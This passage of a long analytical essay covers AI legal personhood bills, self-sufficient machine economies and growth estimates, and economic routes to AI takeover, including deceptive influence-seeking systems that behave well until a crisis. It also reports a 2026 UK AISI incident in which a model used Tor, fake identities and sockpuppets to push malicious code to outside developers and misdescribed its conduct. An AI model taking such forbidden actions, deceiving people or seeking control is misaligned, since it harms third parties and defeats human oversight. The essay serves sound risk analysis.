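- The Missouri House's *HB 1462* (2025) and *HB 1769* (2026) would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them any form of legal personhood. *HB 2286* would forbid government bodies to grant personhood to AI, along with rivers, plants and the weather.
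- In Kentucky, a legislator proposed in September 2026 that AI could neither count as a person nor shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

AI Frontiers points out that existing laws do not address whether an AI system can run a company. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI systems as persons, and no judge was about to do that. The article argues that broad bans on legal personhood for AI are premature, partly because legal status might make it easier to hold AI systems responsible for harm. It suggests that narrower bans, such as bans on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market, would better address the risk that AI systems accumulate wealth. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) goes further and proposes letting AI systems own property and make contracts to avoid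 conflict with people.

A ban on ownership by AI systems would at least make it harder for them to keep what they divert. It would do little about an AI system that manages a trillion dollars for people who never question its decisions. Even Ohio's ban on AI managers would allow a human manager to sign whatever the AI drafts. The Kentucky proposal could be more useful, because people who may go to prison for what they sign have a good reason to read it.

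### When owners can't call the police

Property rights depend on enforcement. If someone occupies a factory, the owner calls the police, and a court decides whose factory it is. If AI systems did the work of the police and the courts, ownership would protect people only as long as those systems enforced property rights.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises economists for tacitly assuming that everyone will keep respecting human property claims, however large. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on such claims against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz adds that if AI systems could own capital, they would end up with all of it, even while respecting human property, because they would invest better.

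Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, thinks property would be much more durable. In *The case for AI property rights*, he points out that the other 49 American states could seize Alaska's wealth, about $1 trillion, because they could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next and would stop working and investing. AI systems with their own property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if people no longer produced anything.

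His main example is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks seized most land and industry after 1917. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot explain the whole decline.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that people who produce nothing are not in the same position as Alaskans. AI systems could seize property only from useless owners, so useful owners would have little to fear. Assadi answered that each AI system would expect newer models to make it useless too, and would not want to set that precedent. This reply requires AI systems to care about what happens to them after they become obsolete. It also fails if AI systems can upgrade themselves, as Assadi acknowledged, although he asked why people could not then be upgraded too.

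Assadi says his argument would not apply to a single AI system powerful enough to act alone, because it would have no partners to frighten. He sees a 5% to 10% chance of the kind of rapid self-improvement that might produce such a system. His argument would also fail if AI systems could coordinate so well that they no longer needed property rights. The closest historical case he finds is Tasmania, where British settlers suddenly encountered people with far simpler technology and no shared legal system, and took everything. He therefore expects human property to be safer if AI systems join the existing economy gradually.

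In some historical cases, seizing one group's property did little to frighten other owners. In the 1830s, the American government forced the Cherokee off land that treaties had guaranteed them. Assadi argues that this hurt the government, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers. But white Americans went on buying land and building businesses, evidently confident that they were not next. AI systems might be just as confident that seizing humans' property would not put their own at risk.

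People could also lose their property through taxation, without AI systems openly seizing it. Many economists favour taxing land according to what it could earn in its most profitable use. If a retired couple's home stood on a site that could earn $500,000 a year as part of a data centre, a 20% tax on that amount would be $100,000 a year. The couple would have to sell at a price reduced by the tax and find another home on land that machines could not use more profitably.

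## When machines could run an economy without people

An AI system that took people's property today would still need human workers to mine copper, repair power lines and run chip factories. If it got rid of them, it would soon stop running too. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra defines a milestone called self-sufficiency, which an AI population would reach once it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. That would take robots, mines, power plants and chip factories as well as capable software.

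Until machines can run an economy without people, dependence on human labour makes any AI takeover harder, because people can refuse to work. But it may not prevent one. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did key physical jobs, since the AI systems might trick or force people into doing them. This obstacle would disappear entirely if there were enough machines able to do all the remaining work.

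### Steel and mining robots

Scott Alexander described such an economy in 2016, in *Ascended Economy?*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program, and an automated investment fund buys its shares. In the end its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If every company went the same way, the economy would build mines, railways and factories without people as workers, owners or customers. (Critch's Production Web, five years later, also ends up needing nothing from outside.)

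The smallest such economy has two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could keep trading even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Suppose a robot takes 5 tonnes of steel to build and produces 20 tonnes over a four-year working life. That is enough steel for four new robots, so 1,000 robots become about a million in five generations. If each robot produces only 4 tonnes, that is enough for four-fifths of a replacement, so 1,000 robots shrink to 328 in five generations and eventually die out. To keep their number steady, each robot must produce 5 tonnes in its lifetime.

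### One missing input

A real machine economy would need thousands of inputs, including electricity, bearings, lubricants and chips. Input-output economics, which tracks what every industry uses from every other, gives the general condition. The machine sector must be able to choose levels of production at which, for every input *i*,

x_i > a_i1·x_1 + a_i2·x_2 + … + a_in·x_n

x_i is the amount of input *i* the sector makes, and a_ij is the amount of input *i* it uses up in making one unit of product *j*, including wear on machines. The condition has to hold for all inputs at once, because a surplus of steel cannot make up for a shortage of chips.

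The mathematician John von Neumann turned this into a measure of growth. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) defines the growth factor as the largest number ρ for which the economy can produce at least ρ times as much of every good as it uses. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* describes such an economy as closed, because it relies on no outside source for any good. The economy expands if ρ is above 1 and contracts if it is below 1. In the steel loop, ρ is 4 per generation.

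Suppose each robot also needs a set of chips, and only people can build the machines that print the chips. One printing machine makes chips for 100,000 robots before it wears out. The machine sector wears out these printing machines but can't build them, so ρ falls from 4 to zero, however cheap steel becomes.

This economy would look extremely successful until shortly before it collapsed. If people disappeared and left ten new printing machines behind, there would be chips for a million more robots. Starting from 1,000, the robots would quadruple four times and use 340,000 sets of chips. The fifth generation would need 1,024,000 sets but get only the remaining 660,000, leaving none for a sixth.

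The machines might also work around the missing input, for example by using cruder chips they could make themselves. They would need only one workable set of production methods, a point Alexander makes tentatively about self-sustaining loops in general.

### Who would buy the output?

An obvious objection is that an economy exists to supply consumers. When an industry today produces only for itself, investors eventually notice that nobody wants the final product, and the bubble bursts. On this view, an economy with no human customers would be a larger bubble than any before it.

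Alexander had similar doubts. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve human demand directly or indirectly. He thought ownership should also always trace back to a human shareholder, even when a fund owns a fund that owns the company. A rich person could pay for a closed loop of steel and robot production, but Alexander saw no reason why anyone would want to.

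He could imagine a loop forming by accident. If a hundred companies stood between a mine and the nearest consumer, and each slightly misjudged what its customer wanted, the mine might end up serving no human purpose. He also mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. But that loop only raised a price, whereas a physical loop has to keep obtaining steel and power in competition with companies that have paying customers.

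Investment can supply the missing demand for a long time. In 2026 Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, published *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series on how fast an automated economy could grow. One reader asked, "who is buying a car every other day?" Another replied that someone building automated factories on an alien planet would not need the local animals to want the products. The first reader had assumed that people stay in control, so the second suggested that human owners might spend everything on an arms race or on remaking the world to fit an ideology. War economies have done something like this, as in 1944, when the American government spent roughly two-fifths of the country's output on the war.

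The first reader rightly considered these special cases, and the objection is strong as long as people own the machines and want to consume something. Such owners would be unlikely to finance a loop that never paid them. But AI systems with goals of their own could want more factories and computers for their own use, which would make them the customers. A financial crash would not necessarily stop the loop either. If share prices collapsed, human owners might close the steel works, but the works could still make steel. The lack of consumers is therefore a good reason to doubt that people would drift into an ascended economy by accident, but it gives little reason to think that such an economy could not survive.

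### How fast the machines could multiply

Binder's estimates build on von Neumann's method. Suppose an automated sector has $80 million of equipment and produces $100 million of goods a year. It uses up $50 million of materials and power, and spends $10 million replacing worn-out machines. It spends the remaining $40 million on new equipment, so it grows at 50% a year and, if it installs the equipment continuously, doubles in about 17 months. Today's economy cannot do this because it would not have workers for the extra machines.

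For the real economy, Binder used US government data from 2017 on 398 sectors. He assumed that AI and robots could do all the work and that there was no other new technology. The table gives the economy's doubling time in years as he adds more obstacles. The right-hand column gives the times if plants run around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation.

| Obstacles included | Plants run as now | Plants run around the clock |
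|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The calculation assumes a robot that costs $30,000 to build. If it earned $30 an hour working nearly around the clock, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time in the second row would only rise to about two years.

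These figures describe an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output today and would have to reach about 17%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder therefore estimates that after full automation, energy production would take about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. The third part suggests that the economy might eventually double every four to eight months if companies redesigned production for machines, for example by dropping offices and building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

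Researchers at Forethought had already argued for an "industrial explosion" of this kind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that growth should speed up, because twice as many factories would also produce twice as many AI systems to improve the factories. They expect growth to start fairly gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assessed nine arguments against explosive growth and found most unlikely to be decisive. It still judged high confidence in such growth unwarranted, partly because physical bottlenecks could limit production.

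All these estimates assume full automation, so they provide little evidence about when or whether it will happen. Economists who expect slower growth often doubt that assumption. Jones and Tonetti, for example, argue that even when machines do most tasks, the tasks people still do limit output.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) replies that workers freed from automated tasks could move to the tasks that still need people. If people were still needed for one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good answer about growth, but the larger economy would still depend on people and could stop if they refused to do the last 5% of the work.

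### Robots at the end of 2026

Google DeepMind announced its latest model for controlling robots on 10 November 2026 (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Google had tried it with the robot maker Apptronik on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted that Google had not disclosed how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

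Results on other tasks varied widely. The model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging cup and put it on a table in 75%, and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. The model's predecessor had never managed the toolbox or dustpan tasks.

A robot that succeeds at each step 96% of the time would complete a 50-step repair without a mistake only 13% of the time. If it noticed each failure and retried once with the same odds, it would fail twice in a row on only one step in 625, and would complete the repair 92% of the time. So for self-sufficiency, whether robots can recover from mistakes without human help matters more than how often they make them.

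Researchers disagree about whether robots mainly lack better bodies or better control. Binder thinks the problem is control, because mechanical bodies can already do skilled work when something intelligent directs them. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, surgeons operate through machines, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee is more impressed by human hands, which have a huge number of touch sensors, and by human bodies, which can work for decades and heal when cut. Binder's examples are convincing about dexterity but weaker on durability, because people maintained all those machines.

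### Chips, power and repairs

Whether the machine economy grows at all could depend on how long its machines last. If the mining robots wore out after ten months instead of four years, each would yield only about 4 tonnes of steel, and the machine economy would shrink. Lee gives the example of a robot that must return to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow grinds down.

Energy would mostly limit the speed of growth. Power plants take a lot of equipment to build, so energy is slow to double in Binder's model. He estimates that building four times today's stock of buildings and equipment would largely exhaust the world's oil. An economy running on solar power with four hours of battery storage would take about a year and a half to double, compared with less than a year on cheap fossil fuels. Binder agrees with a reader that four hours of storage is not enough.

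Chips are harder to assess. Another reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought chip-making might well be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but conceded that he had not studied them in detail and that there could be a bottleneck within one of his broader sectors. Even a small part can prevent self-sufficiency, just as a lack of printing machines could halt the steel loop even if they were a tiny fraction of its output. Binder's American tables also treat the country as a closed economy, although a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

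Much of the knowledge involved is also tacit, meaning that workers have it but nobody has written it down. In Cotra and Lee's discussion, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee asks how long it would take to restart the chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it could take decades. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because expanding chip production is so profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her answer is more persuasive for chip factories than for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind them, where automation is less profitable. She expects general-purpose robots to do the suppliers' work.

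### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within 20 years, with a median of about 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. He points out that simple delivery robots were still uncommon six years after they seemed ready to spread everywhere. He also expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and have a person carry the parts over and fix breakdowns. The Mercedes trial is modest evidence against that, because sorting parts for a production line is the sort of job he expects companies to leave to people.

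*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a numerical example with a much longer wait, in which machines take over mental work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92. The gap results from assuming that physical work needs 100 million times today's computing power and that computing power grows by about 22% a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, physical automation would take about 27 years.

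Production numbers alone do not rule out Cotra's date. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. A robot that works around the clock can cover the hours of about four people, so these could replace some 40 million workers if they were as capable as people and none had broken down. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people.

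In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she suggests asking how much a sector's output would fall if people stopped working in it. In every major sector, it would still fall by 100%. Tractors and combine harvesters, for example, have multiplied what farmers produce, but they grow nothing by themselves. She calls the point when machines can first produce anything on their own, however badly, "adequacy." It may be hard to tell when a sector has reached that point, because no company would hand over its work to machines that could barely do it.

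People could lose much of their bargaining power well before then. Lee thinks that an AI system could in theory run a society through workers who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. He hopes people would refuse. He also thinks the system would need tens of millions of workers, because people would have to be physically present in many places, such as a mine in Chile or a crawl space with fibre-optic cable. Cotra considers it plausible that a few thousand people could be enough once robots did most of the work. That would make a takeover easier, because a few thousand people are much easier to bribe or threaten than tens of millions. She wants researchers to map the whole chain of production behind AI, count the people it still depends on, and track how fast that number falls.

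## What an AI takeover would look like in economic terms

Much of what an AI takeover would require can be bought or comes with a job, including labour, electricity, lawyers, votes at shareholder meetings and a minister's attention. AI systems could therefore acquire much of it legally. If they still depended on a few thousand technicians, for example, they could pay them well. Alternatively, they could behave well until they were strong enough to seize the rest all at once. The two routes might look much the same in economic statistics for years.

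### Owners in name only

On the legal route, AI systems begin by earning money for the people who own or rent them. The battery maker's AI purchasing agent, for example, saves the company $2 million a year. If the finance director switched the agent off on a Friday, people could take over its work on Monday.

Next, AI systems advise and manage. Their plans turn out well so often that plant managers stop asking for alternatives. Officials at the ministry that subsidises the plant use similar systems to draft rules and assess applications. People still sign everything and could refuse to.

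AI systems then decide how the battery maker invests its profits, and AI fund managers decide which companies can raise money. Most of the money goes to companies that also run on AI, because those companies earn the most.

In the end, owners and officials find they can't direct any of this. The shareholders vote to move production away from the river. The company's systems report that production has moved, or that a contract forbids it, or that the move would cut power to two provinces. As in Christiano's story of perfect reports, nobody can tell whether the answer is true. His *What failure looks like* calls such changes "bloodless revolutions".

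Loss of control through automation is a takeover, rather than just a drift away from human purposes, if the AI systems use their economic position to keep it. For example, they might fund the opponent of a legislator who proposes a public audit. Outsiders would find this hard to distinguish from ordinary lobbying.

The figures in the table are invented, but they show how the stages might differ in an economy whose output starts at 100.

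| | AI earns | AI manages | AI invests | Owners in name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment that AI directs | 5% | 30% | 70% | 95% |
| Company sales that are between automated firms | 1% | 10% | 45% | 85% |
| Production that runs without people | 1% | 5% | 30% | 90% |
| Output that people consume | 70% | 65% | 45% | 14% |
| Output lost in the year after switching AI off | 2% | 15% | 60% | 95% |
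| Total output | 100 | 160 | 400 | 2,000 |
| What people consume | 70 | 104 | 180 | 280 |

National accounts routinely publish only one of the five percentages, the share that people consume. They record that the battery maker spent $80 million on a coating line, but not whether a director or a program chose it. Tax offices in many countries can see sales from one company to another, but they don't know which companies are automated. A very small payroll alongside very large sales would be a clue that a company produces without people. No records show the cost of switching off, and people might learn it only from an accident.

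The share of investment that AI directs could rise well before the share of production that runs without people, because a company can let AI make its spending decisions almost immediately but needs years to replace its workers with robots. An early sign of a takeover might therefore be a company that still has many human employees but whose investment plan was written entirely by AI.

None of the first four figures proves a loss of control. For example, index funds already invest trillions of dollars by formula, but their managers can change the formula. The cost of switching off the AI systems matters more, because it determines whether people could act on the other figures.

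### Why GDP and profits would look healthy

GDP is the sum of household consumption, investment, government spending, and net exports. It counts a factory that makes parts for other factories the same way as one that makes prams. In the table, output grows twentyfold, and most of the growth is investment that AI directs.

AI systems could divert money without changing total profits or GDP. Suppose a battery maker's AI manager overpays by $10 million a year for software from a company that other AI systems control. The battery maker's profit falls by $10 million and the software company's rises by the same amount. GDP also doesn't measure how dependent an economy has become on AI. An economy that would lose 60% of its output if its AI systems were switched off can have the same GDP as one that would lose 2%.

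*What failure looks like* adds a more suspicious reason, which is that the AI systems would be working towards easily measured goals, including appearing prosperous. The prosperity could still be real. People in the last column of the table consume four times as much as people in the first.

Investment and government take 86% of output in the last column, which a statistician could still find odd. China has invested more than 40% of its output for most of the past twenty years, and even that is exceptional for a large country. But owners who were saving for later could produce the same 86%, so their advisers would have a plausible explanation. A better test would be whether shareholders could withdraw their profits and spend them on something their AI managers had advised against.

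### Good behaviour until a shock

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes the sudden route, in which AI systems seek influence for any purpose. Nobody would have to build such a system on purpose. Training searches through a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well, and a system that sought influence would score well because doing a job well is a good way to be given more to do.

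Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Influence would be useful for many different goals, and the developer's intended goal is one narrow target. But training changes a system little by little, so the system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was capable enough to benefit from scheming. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. It would then be hard to remove, because if a company gives more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best strategy for a system seeking it.

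Early on, these systems earn money for their owners and give ministers sensible advice. Now and then one fails badly. An automated company might take the money it holds and disappear, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources when officials try to shut it down. People deal with these cases, and if they do it well, there may never be a medium-sized failure that alarms everyone.

Once people would be unable to recover from many automated systems failing together, a system that seeks influence has more to gain from its position after a collapse than from carrying on as before.

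An AI takeover need not involve a conspiracy. Suppose people can restore order as long as fewer than 30% of automated systems are out of action or working against them. Normally, a system that rebelled alone would be shut down, so each system keeps working. But if a cyberattack has already knocked out 25%, a rebellion by another 5% is enough to stop people from restoring order, and each system can infer this independently. Christiano therefore expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some systems fail because of the shock, their failures push others into conditions they were never trained for, and frightened people make the situation worse.

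The outcome in this example also depends on how common influence-seeking systems are. If only one in 100 systems sought influence, that cyberattack would not be enough.

The five figures would not have to be extreme before a takeover. The economy in the "AI invests" column would be dependent enough on AI, since switching it off would already lose 60% of a year's output. The last GDP figure before the shock would probably be good. The recovery would differ from that of an ordinary recession, in which output and household consumption fall together and later recover together. After a takeover, output might recover as the AI systems rebuilt what they needed, while consumption did not. When American share prices collapsed in May 2010, many trading programs shut down and people sorted out the trades that evening. In Christiano's scenario, the AI systems would still be there after the crash, and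 people would probably be unable to get rid of them.

He also describes a version with no visible crash. Military leaders give an order and find that the army, by now largely automated, ignores it, though nothing in the economic statistics would change that day. They panic and try to respond, but their response has to go through the same kind of systems.

### Who has the weapons

Carl Shulman has objected that Christiano's telling of these stories misleads readers into imagining a takeover without robot armies. He argues that every effective army would be robotic by the time of a takeover, so even a united humanity could not win a conflict with AI systems. Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of the sudden route.

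The objection applies to the legal route too. Contracts and share certificates would explain how AI systems gained their position, but not why people could not take it back. A parliament can cancel a contract or nationalise a company in a week, but it could not enforce that decision if the police and the army depended on AI systems that refused to carry it out. The other five figures therefore need a sixth, which is the share of police and military strength that would remain under human control if the automated part stopped.

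AI systems could also combine force with commerce. In his interview with Patel, Shulman listed ways AI systems might take over, most of them violent, such as building mechanical armies, threatening retaliation with biological weapons, or using cyberattacks to capture infrastructure. But AI systems could also offer technology and other advantages to countries that cooperated with them. A poor country with a hostile neighbour might find such an offer hard to refuse, and accepting it would give the AI systems land, factories and a friendly government without their having to use force.

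### The economy in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues, combines the two routes. In the worse of its two endings, a leading American company releases a system called Agent-5 in 2028. People lose their jobs, but output and tax revenue grow extraordinarily fast, and politicians advised by Agent-5 are unusually generous to the unemployed. The United States and China set up special economic zones where robots can build factories and more robots without the usual permits. Production reaches about a million robots a month.

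The two countries' AI systems then arrange a peace treaty and hand its enforcement to a successor they design together, which secretly serves their goals. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones and needs the land where people live. Because the successor has captured governments and the media, it easily gets permission to expand. A few months later, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Until then, nearly every official economic statistic in the story would have been excellent. In the other ending, people slow down in time and replace the dangerous system with one they can monitor, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

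AI 2027 never presented that year as certain. In December 2025, the team's new forecasting model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the original model had, and in 2026 the team moved its estimates part of the way back. These revisions mostly concern how soon AI will automate its own research, so they don't affect the order of events in the economy.

Binder estimated that, with today's technology, energy production would take about four years to double for the first time after full automation. A robot economy that fills its zones and much of the ocean in the two years after 2028 would therefore need far better technology almost at once. The scenario assumes that superintelligent AI supplies it. If it did not, people would have more time to notice that the zones were consuming most of their own output.

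### Trade or seizure

An AI system with its own goals might do better by trading lawfully than by trying to seize control. Suppose it values complete control at 100, a failed attempt at 0, and what it expects to gain from lawful trade at 10. The expected value of an attempt is then 100 times its chance of success, so an attempt is better than trade only if that chance is above 10%. If the expected gain from trade were 50, the chance would have to be above 50%.

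The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base their argument for AI rights on this reasoning. An AI system today owns nothing, can't enforce a promise, and can be deleted or retrained if its developer finds that it has the wrong goals. Staying within the law is then worth about 0 to the system, so even a 1% chance of a successful takeover is worth taking. People who understand this have a reason to shut the system down first, which gives it a further reason to act early. Both sides would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other not to attack.

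Salib and Goldstein propose to change this by giving AI systems the basic rights to own property, make contracts and sue, which companies already have. They think these rights would work better than a promise not to harm AI systems, because trade consists of many small exchanges. Each side can see whether the other has delivered and loses future business if it cheats.

One objection is that trade also gives AI systems money, which improves their chances of seizing control. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of seizing control now, and ten years of trade would raise that to 60%. Suppose also that a tenth of everything it could gain is available in those ten years, and that trade always brings it half of what is available.

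| Strategy | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Seize now | 20% of 100 | 20 |
| Trade for good | half of 100 | 50 |
| Trade for ten years, then seize | half of 10, plus 60% of 90 | 59 |

The rights prevent an attack today, but the AI system's best plan is to trade for ten years and then attack. Until then, it would behave exactly like a system that intended to keep the peace. If people could keep its later chance of success below 50%, peace would remain the better choice for the system, so the proposal works best for AI systems that are numerous and individually weak.

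The proposal also depends on AI systems believing that the rights will last. If a system thought there was a 50% chance that voters would soon repeal them, trade would be worth only about 25 to it, and seizing would be the better choice if its chance of success were above 25%. Some American states are banning legal personhood for AI, which gives such a system little reason to expect lasting rights.

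At the other extreme, an AI system that already gets 95 out of 100 units of resources lawfully would gain little from violence, and would need better than a 95% chance of success to make it worthwhile. But people would have only the remaining 5. Property rights could make a sudden, violent takeover less attractive by making a lawful one easier. That may be an acceptable tradeoff if people's share is secure and grows quickly. It would be secure only if people, or AI systems with an interest in property rights, could still defend it, and a system with 95% of the resources may well have a high enough chance of success to try taking the rest.

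Until machines can run an economy alone, their dependence on human labour makes a takeover less attractive to an AI system. If a successful takeover would leave the system with factories it could not maintain, success might be worth 20 instead of 100. Even trade worth 10 would then be the better choice if the chance of success were below 50%.

### Seventeen actions by one model

All of these calculations assume that AI systems care about resources and can wait for the right moment to act. The most revealing test of how real systems behave happened by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against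 real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data, but the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, the model first tried permitted methods. When they failed, it noticed that a machine on the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It decided to plant malicious code in a GitHub project belonging to people unconnected with the test, so that the machine might download it.

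Mythos 5 opened an account through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It submitted the code and emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer tested the code in isolation and warned that it was malicious, so Mythos 5 created another account to vouch for it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix it and tried to add the malicious code again. A maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

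A dishonest supplier would also use false names, false references and pressure on the person who has to sign to get a bad contract past the battery maker. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had made the difference between failure and success.

On 23 October, Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people or organisations. Anthropic also replayed the worst run many times without real internet access. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% after the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might get hurt. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, it stopped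 by itself only 2% of the time, and 5% of the time when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum kept it going. If so, a warning is much more effective before an agent commits to a plan than afterwards.

The institute's researchers tested both what Mythos 5 would say about the attack and what it would do. Long runs produce more text than a model can handle, so software regularly replaces the record with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the summary also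 contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported carrying on. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they admit this is hard to establish.

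They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common such attacks were.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for holding back, when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
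| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because it ran into difficulties, so this result is little evidence of what it would do with more skill or an easier target. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its output stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

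### Better training or better guessing?

Newer models also did better in Anthropic's replays. Bot Mutiny reports that none of them, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, attacked in more than 13% of replays. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. The newer Claude models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of the simulated challenges.

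This finding is the most worrying one for the sudden route to takeover. Low rates of misbehavior in tests could come from a system that behaved well only while doing so served its goals, or from a well-behaved system that happened to be good at spotting tests, and the institute's data cannot distinguish between them.

In other respects, Mythos 5 behaved very differently from the patient systems in Christiano's story. It risked discovery for the sake of a puzzle, and it sought resources as a step in its task. In a separate incident that Anthropic analysed in September, Mythos 5 tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to get a phone number, which it needed to register an email address so that it could publish a malicious software package. Anthropic found no sign in that case, or in three others involving different Claude models, of goals beyond the task, coordination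 between agents or attempts to evade oversight. Anthropic had searched some 481 million records for similar or worse incidents and found no others. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) judged it very unlikely that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

The British incident comes slightly closer to joint action. UK AISI reports that one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. They were still only trying to solve the challenge. One mistake by the testers also led agents to the same misconduct in separate runs, without any agreement among them. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with the faulty instructions.

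Both analyses cover hacking tests, in which the model's job is to break into something, so they cannot show how often an agent that runs purchasing or investment would lie to get its way. Faulty instructions had also made success nearly impossible in the worst run, although UK AISI says some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Companies also set managers targets that nobody can meet honestly, so agents could face similar conditions in business.

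The evidence therefore best supports the claim in the takeover stories that some AI systems will deceive people and try to get forbidden resources to complete an assignment. A company that told such a system to maximise profit could start on the legal route even if the system was not secretly seeking power. Neither analysis reports a model that gave up progress on its task to keep money or access for later, as an influence-seeking system would sometimes have to do.

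## How people could keep control or regain it

If a government decided that AI systems ran too much of its economy and wanted people to take over again, switching the systems off would be expensive even if they obeyed. If automated systems produce a share A of the country's output, and people could replace a fraction F of that by going back to older methods, the country would lose a share A(1 − F) of its output.

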